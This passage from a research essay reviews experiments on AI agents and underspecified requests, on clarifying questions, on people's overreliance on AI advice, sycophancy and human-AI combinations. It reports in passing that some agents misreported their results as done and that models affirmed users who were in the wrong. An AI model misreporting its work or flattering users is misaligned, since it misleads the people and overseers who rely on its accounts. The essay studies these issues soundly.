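The agents themselves seldom warned of a gap. In 48 to 93 per cent of runs with everything removed, depending on the agent and benchmark, they showed no sign of noticing one. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 per cent of these runs, and the two agents trained specifically for deep research did so in 2 per cent or fewer. When only the scope was missing, which was the most common gap in the real questions, no agent asked for clarification in more than 2 per cent of runs.

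When agents did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, these answers lost more marks than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. Agents probably noticed the worst gaps most easily, so this does not show that stating assumptions does harm. The score also doesn't measure how useful a stated assumption is to a reader, who can correct it. If the review had opened with "this assumes you want evidence on outreach in general", the director could have done so.

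The study has other limits. AI models wrote the incomplete questions, scored the answers and classified the agents' reactions, although the researchers classified about 190 responses themselves and agreed closely with the model. Wen and colleagues didn't test closed commercial research products, which may handle gaps differently, because those products hide the search steps they wanted to examine. Removing everything is also more extreme than what people usually do, so the single-omission columns are the better guide to ordinary use.

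A more serious limit for the housing case is that the details the study removed from its benchmark questions did not include the purpose of a request or its deadline. The analyst could have added the period, the type of city and the correct technical terms, and received an excellent review of outreach in cities like his. The director would still not have known whether to renew the contract, because the request would still have lacked its purpose and deadline.

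### What agents ask about

A system that cannot infer the need can ask about it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PersonaCUABench* with computer-use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in a web browser. Of the 74 tasks, 38 involved finding information and 36 required an action such as making a booking. For each task, a language model played four different people, such as a retired person with a secondary education or a manager working to a deadline. Each simulated person knew the full instruction, wrote a request in their own words, and answered any questions the agent asked. The agent saw only this conversation.

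Across nine AI models, agents met an average of 69 per cent of a task's requirements when they received the original instruction and 44 per cent when they received a simulated person's request. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0 per cent of the runs with simulated people and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. None of the other seven models asked in more than 5 per cent. These shares include runs in which the request left nothing out, so they don't show how often a model asked when it needed to. Agents asked more often on action tasks, where Astra asked at least one question in 54 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 49 per cent. With many of those questions, the agent was only seeking confirmation from a user who had asked to review the work first.

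Only 24 per cent of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out. Another 53 per cent were about something the user had already said, and 23 per cent were unrelated to any requirement. Even when agents asked about an omitted requirement, they often failed to meet it. On information tasks, they met it in 10 of the 33 cases where they had asked. They met the same requirements 61 per cent of the time when the original instruction stated them.

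Li and colleagues then forced Astra to ask at least one question before it acted. Its completion score on simulated people's requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a change small enough to be chance. The simulated people's answers were part of the problem. In the main experiment, 78 per cent of their answers added details that were not in the task and 9 per cent contradicted it. Some gave the wrong year for a booking. A real director would be unlikely to make that mistake, so the experiment may understate how much asking questions can help.

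The benchmark also suggests that unstated needs are the smaller part of the problem. In 1,230 runs, an agent scored lower on the simulated person's request than on the original instruction. In 60 per cent of these, the agent acted on what the person said but still got something wrong. In only 17 per cent, it lost marks solely on requirements the person had never raised; this share was 23 per cent for the retired users and 6 per cent for the experts. The line between these categories is uncertain, because human annotators and the AI judge agreed only weakly, after correcting for chance, on whether a person had raised a requirement. Even so, an agent that asked perfect questions would still have made many of these mistakes.

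Whether anyone notices a gap depends partly on what is missing. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks with full instructions, and then with the goal, the context or the constraints made ambiguous or left out. Each agent paired one of five models with one of four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with information and runs its tools. The table gives the percentage of runs in which agents finished the task, obeyed the constraints, and did both.

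| Missing from the instructions | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Agents that were not given a goal usually failed to finish, which the person waiting for the work will notice. Agents that were given a goal but not the constraints finished as often as agents with full instructions, but broke a rule in every task they finished. The agents were hardly at fault, because nobody had told them the rules the benchmark applied. But the person who receives the work gets no sign that anything is wrong. If the city must give its contractor three months' notice, a recommendation that ignores the notice period will look as finished as one that respects it.

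Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering them by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result under full instructions. On this estimate, the success rate would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints. The harness, the software in which the model runs, also affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the conditions with incomplete instructions, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. An organisation that buys a model known for asking questions may therefore find that it seldom asks any in the harness the organisation uses.

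### Which questions are worth asking

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions help when an AI agent repairs software from a written report of a fault. They removed different kinds of information from real reports and counted how often the agent's repair passed the project's tests. The agent succeeded on 23.7 per cent of 700 incomplete reports, compared with 43.8 per cent of the full versions. Details of the error, such as the message the program displayed, were most strongly associated with success, ahead of guidance on how to make the repair and a description of what the program should do instead. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative.

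The paper concludes that the information people most often leave out may not be the information that helps most, but its figures are inconsistent. A table lists error details as missing from 65 per cent of poorly specified reports and expected behaviour as missing from 33 per cent, while the text has the two figures reversed. If the table is correct, the most common omission was also the most damaging.

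A useful question must also be answerable by the user. Vijayvargiya and colleagues called a question answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something a person could look up or copy, such as a version number or an error message, while unanswerable ones asked how the program worked internally or asked for a judgment, such as which version would be best. As the number of questions grew, the share that users could answer fell and success levelled off.

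They used these results to train a small model to ask questions. On 250 incomplete reports, the repair agent succeeded 22.4 per cent of the time without any questions and 41.6 per cent of the time with the full report. GPT-5's questions, about five per report, raised success to 35.6 per cent. The small model reached 36.8 per cent with three questions per report. A version trained without the reward for answerable questions reached only 24.4 per cent, so answering its questions gained the user little. The users were again simulated, and a test suite reflects the need only as well as its programmers understood it.

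An analyst's questions to a director would differ. The director can easily answer "Which contract is this about?", but "What would make you decline to renew?" may be more valuable. She may not have worked out the answer to that second question, and there is no full report that a simulated director could copy it from. A model trained to prefer answerable questions might learn to avoid asking it.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) applies the value of information to the system's choice of what to write. The value of a question is how much its answer is expected to improve the output.

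Suppose, with invented figures, that a system estimates a 0.2 chance that the director is deciding about a contract and a 0.8 chance that she only wants to learn about outreach. A general review is worth £30,000 to her if she is learning and nothing if she is deciding. An analysis of the contractor's placement records is worth £80,000 if she is deciding and nothing if she is learning. If the system doesn't ask her which it is, it should write the review, which has an expected worth of £24,000, against £16,000 for the analysis. If it asks, it can produce the document she needs, and the expected worth is 0.2 × 80,000 + 0.8 × 30,000 = £40,000. Asking is therefore worth £16,000, less the cost of her time.

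The same calculation gives a value of zero if the system assigns zero probability to a contract decision, because it would then write the review regardless. An agent that never considers that a request may be meant to inform a decision will see no reason to ask about one, even if it calculates well.

M R and colleagues used image generation to train an assistant to ask better questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details, and had a model turn the rest into a short request. The assistant questioned a simulated user, then wrote its own full description and was rewarded for the share of hidden details it recovered. When it could ask one question for each hidden detail, training raised that share from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent. When it could ask no questions, the trained version recovered 13.6 per cent and the untrained version about the same, 14.8 per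 cent, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. When the trained assistant could choose when to stop asking, it tended to stop too early and recovered less.

In another study, 76 people each tried to get the assistant to reproduce a photograph. With the trained assistant, they got closer matches in less time and with fewer questions. This is better evidence than a simulation, and it shows that AI systems can learn to ask real people for what they have left out. But the participants had seen the photograph they were trying to match. The training also counted every hidden detail equally, while in the housing case the fact that a contract expires on Friday matters more than everything else the analyst could have added.

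### Why more testing does not close the gap

Developers cannot avoid these difficulties by checking an agent's work more thoroughly if they derive the standard for the check from the request, because anything missing from the request will also be missing from the test. Suppose two directors in different cities send identical requests for the evidence on street outreach, one to decide on a contract and the other to prepare a lecture. Any test based only on the request will give the same review the same mark in both cases, although only the lecturer can use it. Stricter tests will not distinguish the two cases, because the testers have no information about how they differ. In software engineers' terms, verification (checking work against its specification) cannot replace validation (checking that it meets the user's need).

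In PersonaCUABench, simulated people's satisfaction did not always match whether an agent met the stated requirements. In 646 runs, an agent met every requirement of the original task for a simulated person. The person gave the top rating in 62.7 per cent of these runs and three or lower, out of five, in 25.9 per cent. When the request was simply the original instruction, the figures were 84.1 and 9.5 per cent. One simulated retired person was satisfied even though the agent failed every requirement. She had left out three businesses named in the instruction and just asked for a gym nearby, and the agent found a different gym.

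These ratings are rough. Two human annotators matched the simulated person's rating exactly in only about 37 per cent of cases, though they were usually within a point. In one pair of runs, both agents stopped before sending the same job offer because the simulated person wanted to confirm the price first. She rated one agent five out of five and the other two out of five. The argument about testing does not depend on these ratings, because it follows from what the testers have available.

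The argument is also narrower than it may seem. An agent can use knowledge from outside the request to guess that a housing director in March is probably thinking about contracts, then test its work against that guess, though the test will only be as good as the guess. The argument also doesn't apply to tests that involve the decision-maker. If the analyst shows the director a half-page outline and she says it isn't what she needs, he has learned something that wasn't in her request.

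### Newer models, better records and direct use

These experiments show that AI systems often miss what the decision-maker needs. None of them gave the same incomplete requests to human analysts, so they do not show whether AI systems miss it more often than the junior employees whose work they might do. An optimist could add that newer models ask more questions, that a system connected to an organisation's records may know its circumstances better than a new analyst does, and that the director could use the AI herself.

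Some newer models ask more questions, but others rarely ask. The two models that asked most in PersonaCUABench, Astra and Opus 5.5, were among the latest released. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came out after Astra and asked in 2 per cent of information runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in none. Asking more often did not go with a smaller relative loss. Grok 4.6 asked in about 1 per cent of information runs and had the smallest relative loss of all nine models when simulated people made the requests, at 28 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Astra and 31 per cent for Opus 5.5. This comparison does not isolate the effect of asking, because the models differ in many other ways, but it suggests that how often a system asks questions is a poor measure of how well it understands what people need.

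Whether access to records helps is harder to assess. Li and colleagues reran Astra with the simulated person's profile visible to the agent, including age, income, patience and attitude to risk. Completion on information tasks fell slightly, by 0.027. The agent gave retired users shorter answers, which met fewer requirements and did not please them more. The profile evidently did not show the agent what the person wanted this time. In AM-BENCH, agents with unclear context could search the files and tools available to them, but they used far more computation without making up for the unclear context.

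Neither experiment gave an agent the kind of information found in an organisation's records. A system that could read the city's contracts, the director's calendar and her correspondence with the councillor might well connect a question about outreach with a contract that expires on Friday, which a new analyst without those files could not do. This seems to be the optimist's strongest claim, and giving an agent a profile of someone's age and habits is a weak test of it. But the records would probably not show whether the director puts the chance that the provider is effective at 0.7 or at 0.62, or whether she has already made up her mind, and those facts determine what a review is worth to her.

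Some evidence for direct use comes from people with needs of their own. The three junior researchers in the deep research study used the agent themselves, noticed when a report missed the point, and tried again until they got one that didn't. The director could do the same, and would see within a minute that the review left out her contractor, which the analyst had no way to notice. Of the people who judged AI output in these experiments, only those three researchers had a real use for it. The participants in the image study matched photographs the experimenters had chosen, and the annotators in PersonaCUABench rated work for imaginary users.

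Direct use takes the decision-maker's time, and saving that time may be why she employs an analyst. Wen and colleagues point out that a layperson who finds a mismatch only after reading a long report must work out what was missing and run the research again. She may also miss the mismatch. In PersonaCUABench, the agent failed to complete an action in 800 runs. Simulated people believed it had done the task in 56 per cent of those runs, and in 27 per cent once they saw what had changed on the website. Some of the agents had stopped because the person asked them to, but others had misreported their results.

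The director would also be working from a list of what matters that she made without help. Business students and executives left about half of their objectives off such lists. An AI system that gets information only from her would also lack what the outreach workers or their clients would have added.

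## Do people question what AI gives them?

The analyst failed to notice that the answer did not help the director. A director who typed the question herself would still have to notice this. Psychologists and economists have recently run large experiments on how closely people examine AI output, and nearly all of these experiments measure whether people catch wrong answers.

### Cognitive surrender

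In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

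Participants typed answers to seven puzzles. Those with AI access could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much as they liked or not at all. For each puzzle, randomly assigned hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification in both cases. The table gives the percentage of puzzles people solved in the first and third experiments.

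| Experiment | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| 3, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, in a university laboratory, access to a chatbot that gave correct answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and access to one that gave wrong answers lowered it by 14 (rounded to 15 in the paper's abstract). These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people with access never opened the chatbot. If a wrong chatbot affected only the people who opened it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points.

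Accounts of this work give two figures for how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. The rate was 79.8 per cent in the first experiment and 73.2 per cent across all three. Both are shares of the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, not of all the puzzles on which it was wrong. Across the three experiments, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7 per cent of these cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1 per cent.

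Shaw and Nave describe people as showing cognitive surrender when they adopt AI output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about the result. They also regard cognitive surrender as broader than automation bias because it describes a general disposition as well as particular errors.

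The rates at which people followed the chatbot probably exaggerate how much they surrendered to it. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach on their own, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already thought of 10 cents and then read it in the chat would count as having surrendered. The drop in accuracy is better evidence because it compares people who had the chatbot with people who didn't.

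AI access also made people more confident. In the first experiment, those without it rated their confidence at 65 out of 100 and those with it at 77, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who had received more wrong answers were not detectably less confident.

The second experiment gave half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, they solved 32.6 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 46.9 per cent for people with unlimited time. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit reduced accuracy from 80.0 to 71.3 per cent when the chatbot was right and from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. With correct advice, people under time pressure therefore still did better than people with unlimited time and no AI. They followed wrong advice about as often as people without a time limit, but rarely replaced it with the correct answer.

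In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback only together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. Feedback may account for much of the difference, since participants could learn from it that the chatbot made mistakes. An analyst who forwards a report seldom learns so quickly whether it was any good.

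Even people with pay and feedback scored about 19 points lower with a wrong chatbot than without one, compared with about 12 points lower for the others. The group with pay and feedback had become better at solving the puzzles themselves, so following a wrong chatbot lowered their scores more. However, the scores without AI are based on only one puzzle per person.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI affects people's decision to answer at all. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model, Step 3.5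 Flash, was almost always wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. A replication found 44 and 3 per cent. The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and declining cost nothing. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on screen without anyone asking for it. The table gives percentages of all questions.

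| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 3 | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 3 | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 4, advice automatic | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 4, advice automatic | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

People with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right. In the second experiment, their average confidence was 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake, compared with 30 for people without AI.

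With money at stake, people asked the AI for advice less often and got more answers right, but they still answered "I don't know" to far fewer questions than people without AI. In the third experiment, each question came with a reminder of the payments. People without AI lost about half a cent per question on average and people with AI lost about six cents, when they could have lost nothing by always answering "I don't know."

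Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to make it fail, and someone who had found AI good at trivia could reasonably have expected it to do well here. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. In the experiments without payments, a wrong guess also carried no penalty, so people had little reason to decline to answer.

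The experiments measured error, not whether an answer fit the decision-maker's needs, but the finding still matters for the housing case. An honest reply to the director might have been that research on outreach cannot settle whether to renew this contract. That reply amounts to "I don't know", which is harder to send when a finished review is already on the screen.

### What people say about their own checking

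Unlike both sets of experiments, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) looked at people's jobs. It surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. Respondents said they had shifted from producing material to checking it, integrating it into their work and steering the task. They reported spending less effort gathering information and more verifying it, and they still had to adapt drafts to particular needs and standards. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

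Survey respondents said they examined AI output because they wanted better work, feared bad consequences or hoped to build their skills. They skipped this when they were short of time, saw checking as outside their job, didn't think of it, or could not improve an answer in an unfamiliar field. Some also counted setting clear goals as critical thinking, and setting goals comes close to judging what a decision-maker needs.

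The survey cannot show whether respondents caught the errors in their work or understood what their managers needed. People who have stopped thinking about an answer may not notice, and Shaw and Nave's participants judged their own performance poorly. The associations with confidence also don't establish causation. Before answering, respondents read examples of critical thinking, including checking the tone of an email and verifying code, which may have encouraged them to describe their own thinking as checking output.

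Chat logs avoid some of these problems. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes research in which most participants solving logic puzzles pasted the question into the chat and accepted the answer with little questioning. Workers may take more care than people solving puzzles for a researcher, but we can't confirm this from the survey.

The form of the AI's help may also affect whether people question it. The psychologist Nicolas Spatola studied this in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024). His later summary, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting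 even obvious errors. The summary doesn't give the size of these effects, and they concern detecting errors rather than judging what a decision-maker needs.

### When it is reasonable not to check

Someone who has received many correct answers in a row from an AI has good reason to check the next one less carefully. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender can be rational, because deferring to a system that is statistically better than oneself can be the best policy.

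Suppose, with invented figures, that a factual error in a review would cost the city £2,000, and that an hour of checking costs £40 and finds half of all such errors. If one review in 20 contains an error, checking saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 2,000 = £50 on average, so the analyst should check. If only one in 50 does, checking saves £20, which is less than it costs, and he should spend the hour on something else, even though he will sometimes forward a mistake.

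Overreliance depends on what a person had reason to believe when they accepted the output, not on whether the output turned out to be right. Relying on a system is reasonable if the person has evidence that it is dependable on this kind of question, the stakes don't justify more effort, and nothing in front of them contradicts the answer. Most experiments count the wrong answers a person accepts, which includes cases where the person judged reasonably but was unlucky.

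Shaw and Nave's participants could check the price of a ball by adding two numbers, so by this standard they have less of an excuse than Marcoccia and colleagues' participants, who could not check the colour of a half-remembered turtle by thinking harder.

People with good reason to rely on an AI can still rely on it so much that their oversight stops being useful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort, and assessed the CVs less accurately, than those with the worse AI. They had good reason to trust it more, but they reduced their effort by more than its quality justified.

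People can also do worse on the questions a model gets wrong while their average accuracy barely changes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of human raters answered 3,957 questions, some of which concerned whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Their overall accuracy was 62.5 per cent unaided and 61.7 per cent when a model gave them a ranked list of possible answers. But on questions the model got wrong, their accuracy was 36.7 per cent unaided and 20.6 per cent with the list. These comparisons are observational, so the list may not have caused the whole difference. Still, an organisation that relies on people to catch a model's mistakes should consider their accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong, which an overall average doesn't show.

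The argument for reasonable reliance also depends on past accuracy being evidence about the present risk. It is evidence about the risk of factual errors, but not necessarily about the risk that a report doesn't fit the decision-maker's needs, because Wen and colleagues found that citations were about equally sound whether or not the question was complete. An analyst who has checked a hundred citations and found them sound has learned that the system cites well, but almost nothing about how many of the reports were usable.

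The two checks also take different amounts of time. Suppose that three in ten requests don't mention the decision they are meant to inform, that a useless review wastes £500, and that asking the director what the review is for would reveal the problem nine times in ten. Asking would take two minutes and save an average of 0.3 × 0.9 × £500 = £135. On these invented figures, the analyst could reasonably skip checking the citations but would still be at fault for not asking.

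### Accepting the question along with the answer

In the puzzle and film experiments, the researchers wrote the questions, so no participant could discover that a question was the wrong one to ask. The experiments show how much effort people put into checking, and someone who won't spend a minute checking the price of a ball may well not wonder what a director needs. But they can't show whether people who do make an effort direct it at the right thing, which the analyst failed to do.

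One experiment suggests that people notice some misfits more easily than others. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content had to identify the legal provision that applied, with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy less when it was out of scope than when it was a near miss. Each case had a correct provision, so the experiment still measured error. But a sound review of street outreach, sent to someone deciding on a street outreach contract, resembles a near miss in having the right subject and much of the right vocabulary.

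*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports the closest test of a mistaken framing. Sycophancy here means an AI system's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe. It matters even when every statement in a response is true, because the system may select statements that fit the user's idea.

Suppose a person is trying to discover a rule about sets of three numbers and thinks two rules equally likely: "any even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two". Suppose also that only one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by two. She tells an AI system that she favours the narrower rule, and it gives her an example that fits. If she treats this as independent evidence, she should now put the chance that the narrower rule is right at

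0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91.

After a second such example the figure is 0.99, even if the wider rule is the true one. If the system had drawn its examples at random from the true rule, the first would have had a 90% chance of showing her that she was wrong. Her reasoning is fine, but she doesn't know that the system chose its examples to match her guess. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that such examples make each person surer of her own guess but, averaged over the guesses people might start with, bring them no closer to the truth.

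They then tested it on 557 people. Everyone saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6, proposed a rule and rated their confidence. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them further examples. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. After three rounds, 29.5 per cent of people had found it when the examples were random, compared with 14.1 per cent when the researchers told the chatbot to contradict people's guesses, 8.4 per cent when they told it to confirm them, and 5.9 per cent when they gave it no instructions about choosing examples. In that last group, people's confidence rose about as much as it did with a chatbot told to be sycophantic.

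The difference in results between random examples and the chatbot's ordinary behaviour was large, though this comparison was exploratory. The difference between confirming and contradicting people's guesses could be due to chance. The researchers had told the confirming chatbot to give only examples that fit the true rule, so its examples misled people without being false.

The analyst was in a similar situation. He assumed that the director wanted a summary of the research, and his checks of the references were consistent with that assumption but did not test it.

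A user can also frame a question by telling only one side of a story. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested AI models on accounts of personal disputes in which human readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of these cases. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who read an AI response that affirmed the user's side of a conflict were more convinced that they were right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than those who read one that agreed with the human consensus. Because both groups read AI responses, the experiments do not show the effect of AI advice compared with no advice.

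Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made that comparison, with more encouraging results. Their 1,500 participants faced decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measures, offering 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their leanings on average, and the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. People who talked to it also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

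A chatbot told to be even more sycophantic did less to bring people's choices together, but left them no further apart than with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the advice contained enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. Someone leaning towards one option may hear a good reason for the other for the first time, even if the chatbot mentions it last.

Batista and Griffiths' participants got examples that depended on their own guess. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants began with a clear decision between two options and had to understand the instructions before proceeding, so they could discuss the actual choice with the chatbot. A director who told an AI system that she was inclined to renew a contract by Friday, and why, might get the same benefit. The analyst's request did not include a decision for the system to discuss.

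## Can someone who could not do the analysis supervise it?

More effort would not necessarily have made the analyst a better supervisor. Suppose the review had relied on a study that compared people who accepted help from outreach workers with people who refused it. Those who accepted may have been more likely to find housing anyway, so the comparison could make outreach look more effective than it is. Because the analyst has never designed or assessed such a study, he could read the passage three times without seeing the problem.

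People can sometimes check work they could not have done. Someone who could not solve a sudoku can still confirm that a completed one is right, because the rules are enough to settle it, and a diner can send back a dish she could not have cooked, because she is the authority on what she likes. The analyst has no simple rule for recognising a sound evidence review, and the director is the one who has to find it useful. There are now enough experiments to test a version of Bainbridge's claim that people with worse judgment than the machine cannot tell which of its outputs to accept.

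### People and AI, together and apart

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well they did it together. It compared the joint result with the better of the two solo results. This is a stricter test than asking whether AI helps people, but an organisation that could get better work from either its staff or the AI alone needs some other reason to combine them.

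They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, so that results on different scales could be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.23 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The combinations did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64.

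The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one study in which an AI system was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People spotting fake reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People classifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

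This supports Bainbridge, though experts can also be worse than the AI. A doctor, for example, can read a scan unaided and still be less accurate than a good AI system. Some of the experiments used doctors and others used students or online workers, and the type of participant made no significant difference. A professional title therefore seems a poor guide to whether someone will improve on an AI's output.

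The kind of task also mattered. When people chose between set options (about 85 per cent of the effect sizes), combining them with AI reduced performance (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as text or an image, performance improved by an average of 0.19. That gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks benefit because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the AI made a complete decision and the person then made the same decision again. An analyst who receives a finished review and decides whether to forward it is doing something closer to those decision tasks, even though someone might call the work writing.

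Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that people excel at the parts of a task that require understanding context. If so, an analyst might do better by handling the question and leaving the search for evidence to the AI than by reviewing everything the AI does.

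The results varied enormously between experiments, and the comparison is slightly biased against combinations because picking the higher of two noisy scores inflates the baseline. A more serious limit is that the search covered experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023, before most research on people working with generative AI. AI systems now outperform people at more tasks, so if the pattern holds, more combinations would do worse than the baseline, but that is an extrapolation. The experiments also measured accuracy, error or quality on tasks the researchers had set, so they did not directly measure whether the work met a decision-maker's need.

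### Learning when to trust the machine

A person might learn to supervise an AI by seeing how its answers turn out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that few had given people this chance. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and never told participants the right answers. Only ten studies included conditions with outcome feedback, in which people learned the correct answer after each case. The table gives the reanalysis's estimates of g, again compared with the better of human or AI alone, with 95 per cent credible intervals.

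| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those in which the AI explained its output | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all the experiments, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. The Bayes factor was 2.4, meaning the data were 2.4 times as likely under a model with an effect of feedback as under a model without one. The evidence was stronger among experiments where the AI gave explanations, with a Bayes factor of 21. Feedback made no detectable difference where the AI gave none.

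Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not help on average. Berger and colleagues suggest this is because an explanation helps only people who can learn from results whether to believe it. Someone who has not learned this way may find a fluent explanation equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong.

Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. No study had assigned feedback at random, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways, and the estimate for feedback combined with explanations rests on 24 effect sizes. They note that feedback teaches little when it is late or noisy, and the analyst's feedback on outreach research would be both. If the city renews the contract and rough sleeping falls, he still won't know whether the review described the evidence correctly. But he could ask the director whether the review was useful and find out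 within minutes. People in his position may be able to learn quickly what their director needs, even if they never learn to judge the research.

### How good a reviewer has to be

A short calculation shows why a weak reviewer can make good output worse. Suppose an AI system is right with probability *a*. A reviewer wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs and repairs a share *r* of its wrong ones. The final output is right when the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, or when the AI was wrong and the reviewer repaired it. Joint accuracy is therefore

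a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r.

This exceeds *a* only if (1 − a)r is greater than af, or equivalently if

r/f > a/(1 − a).

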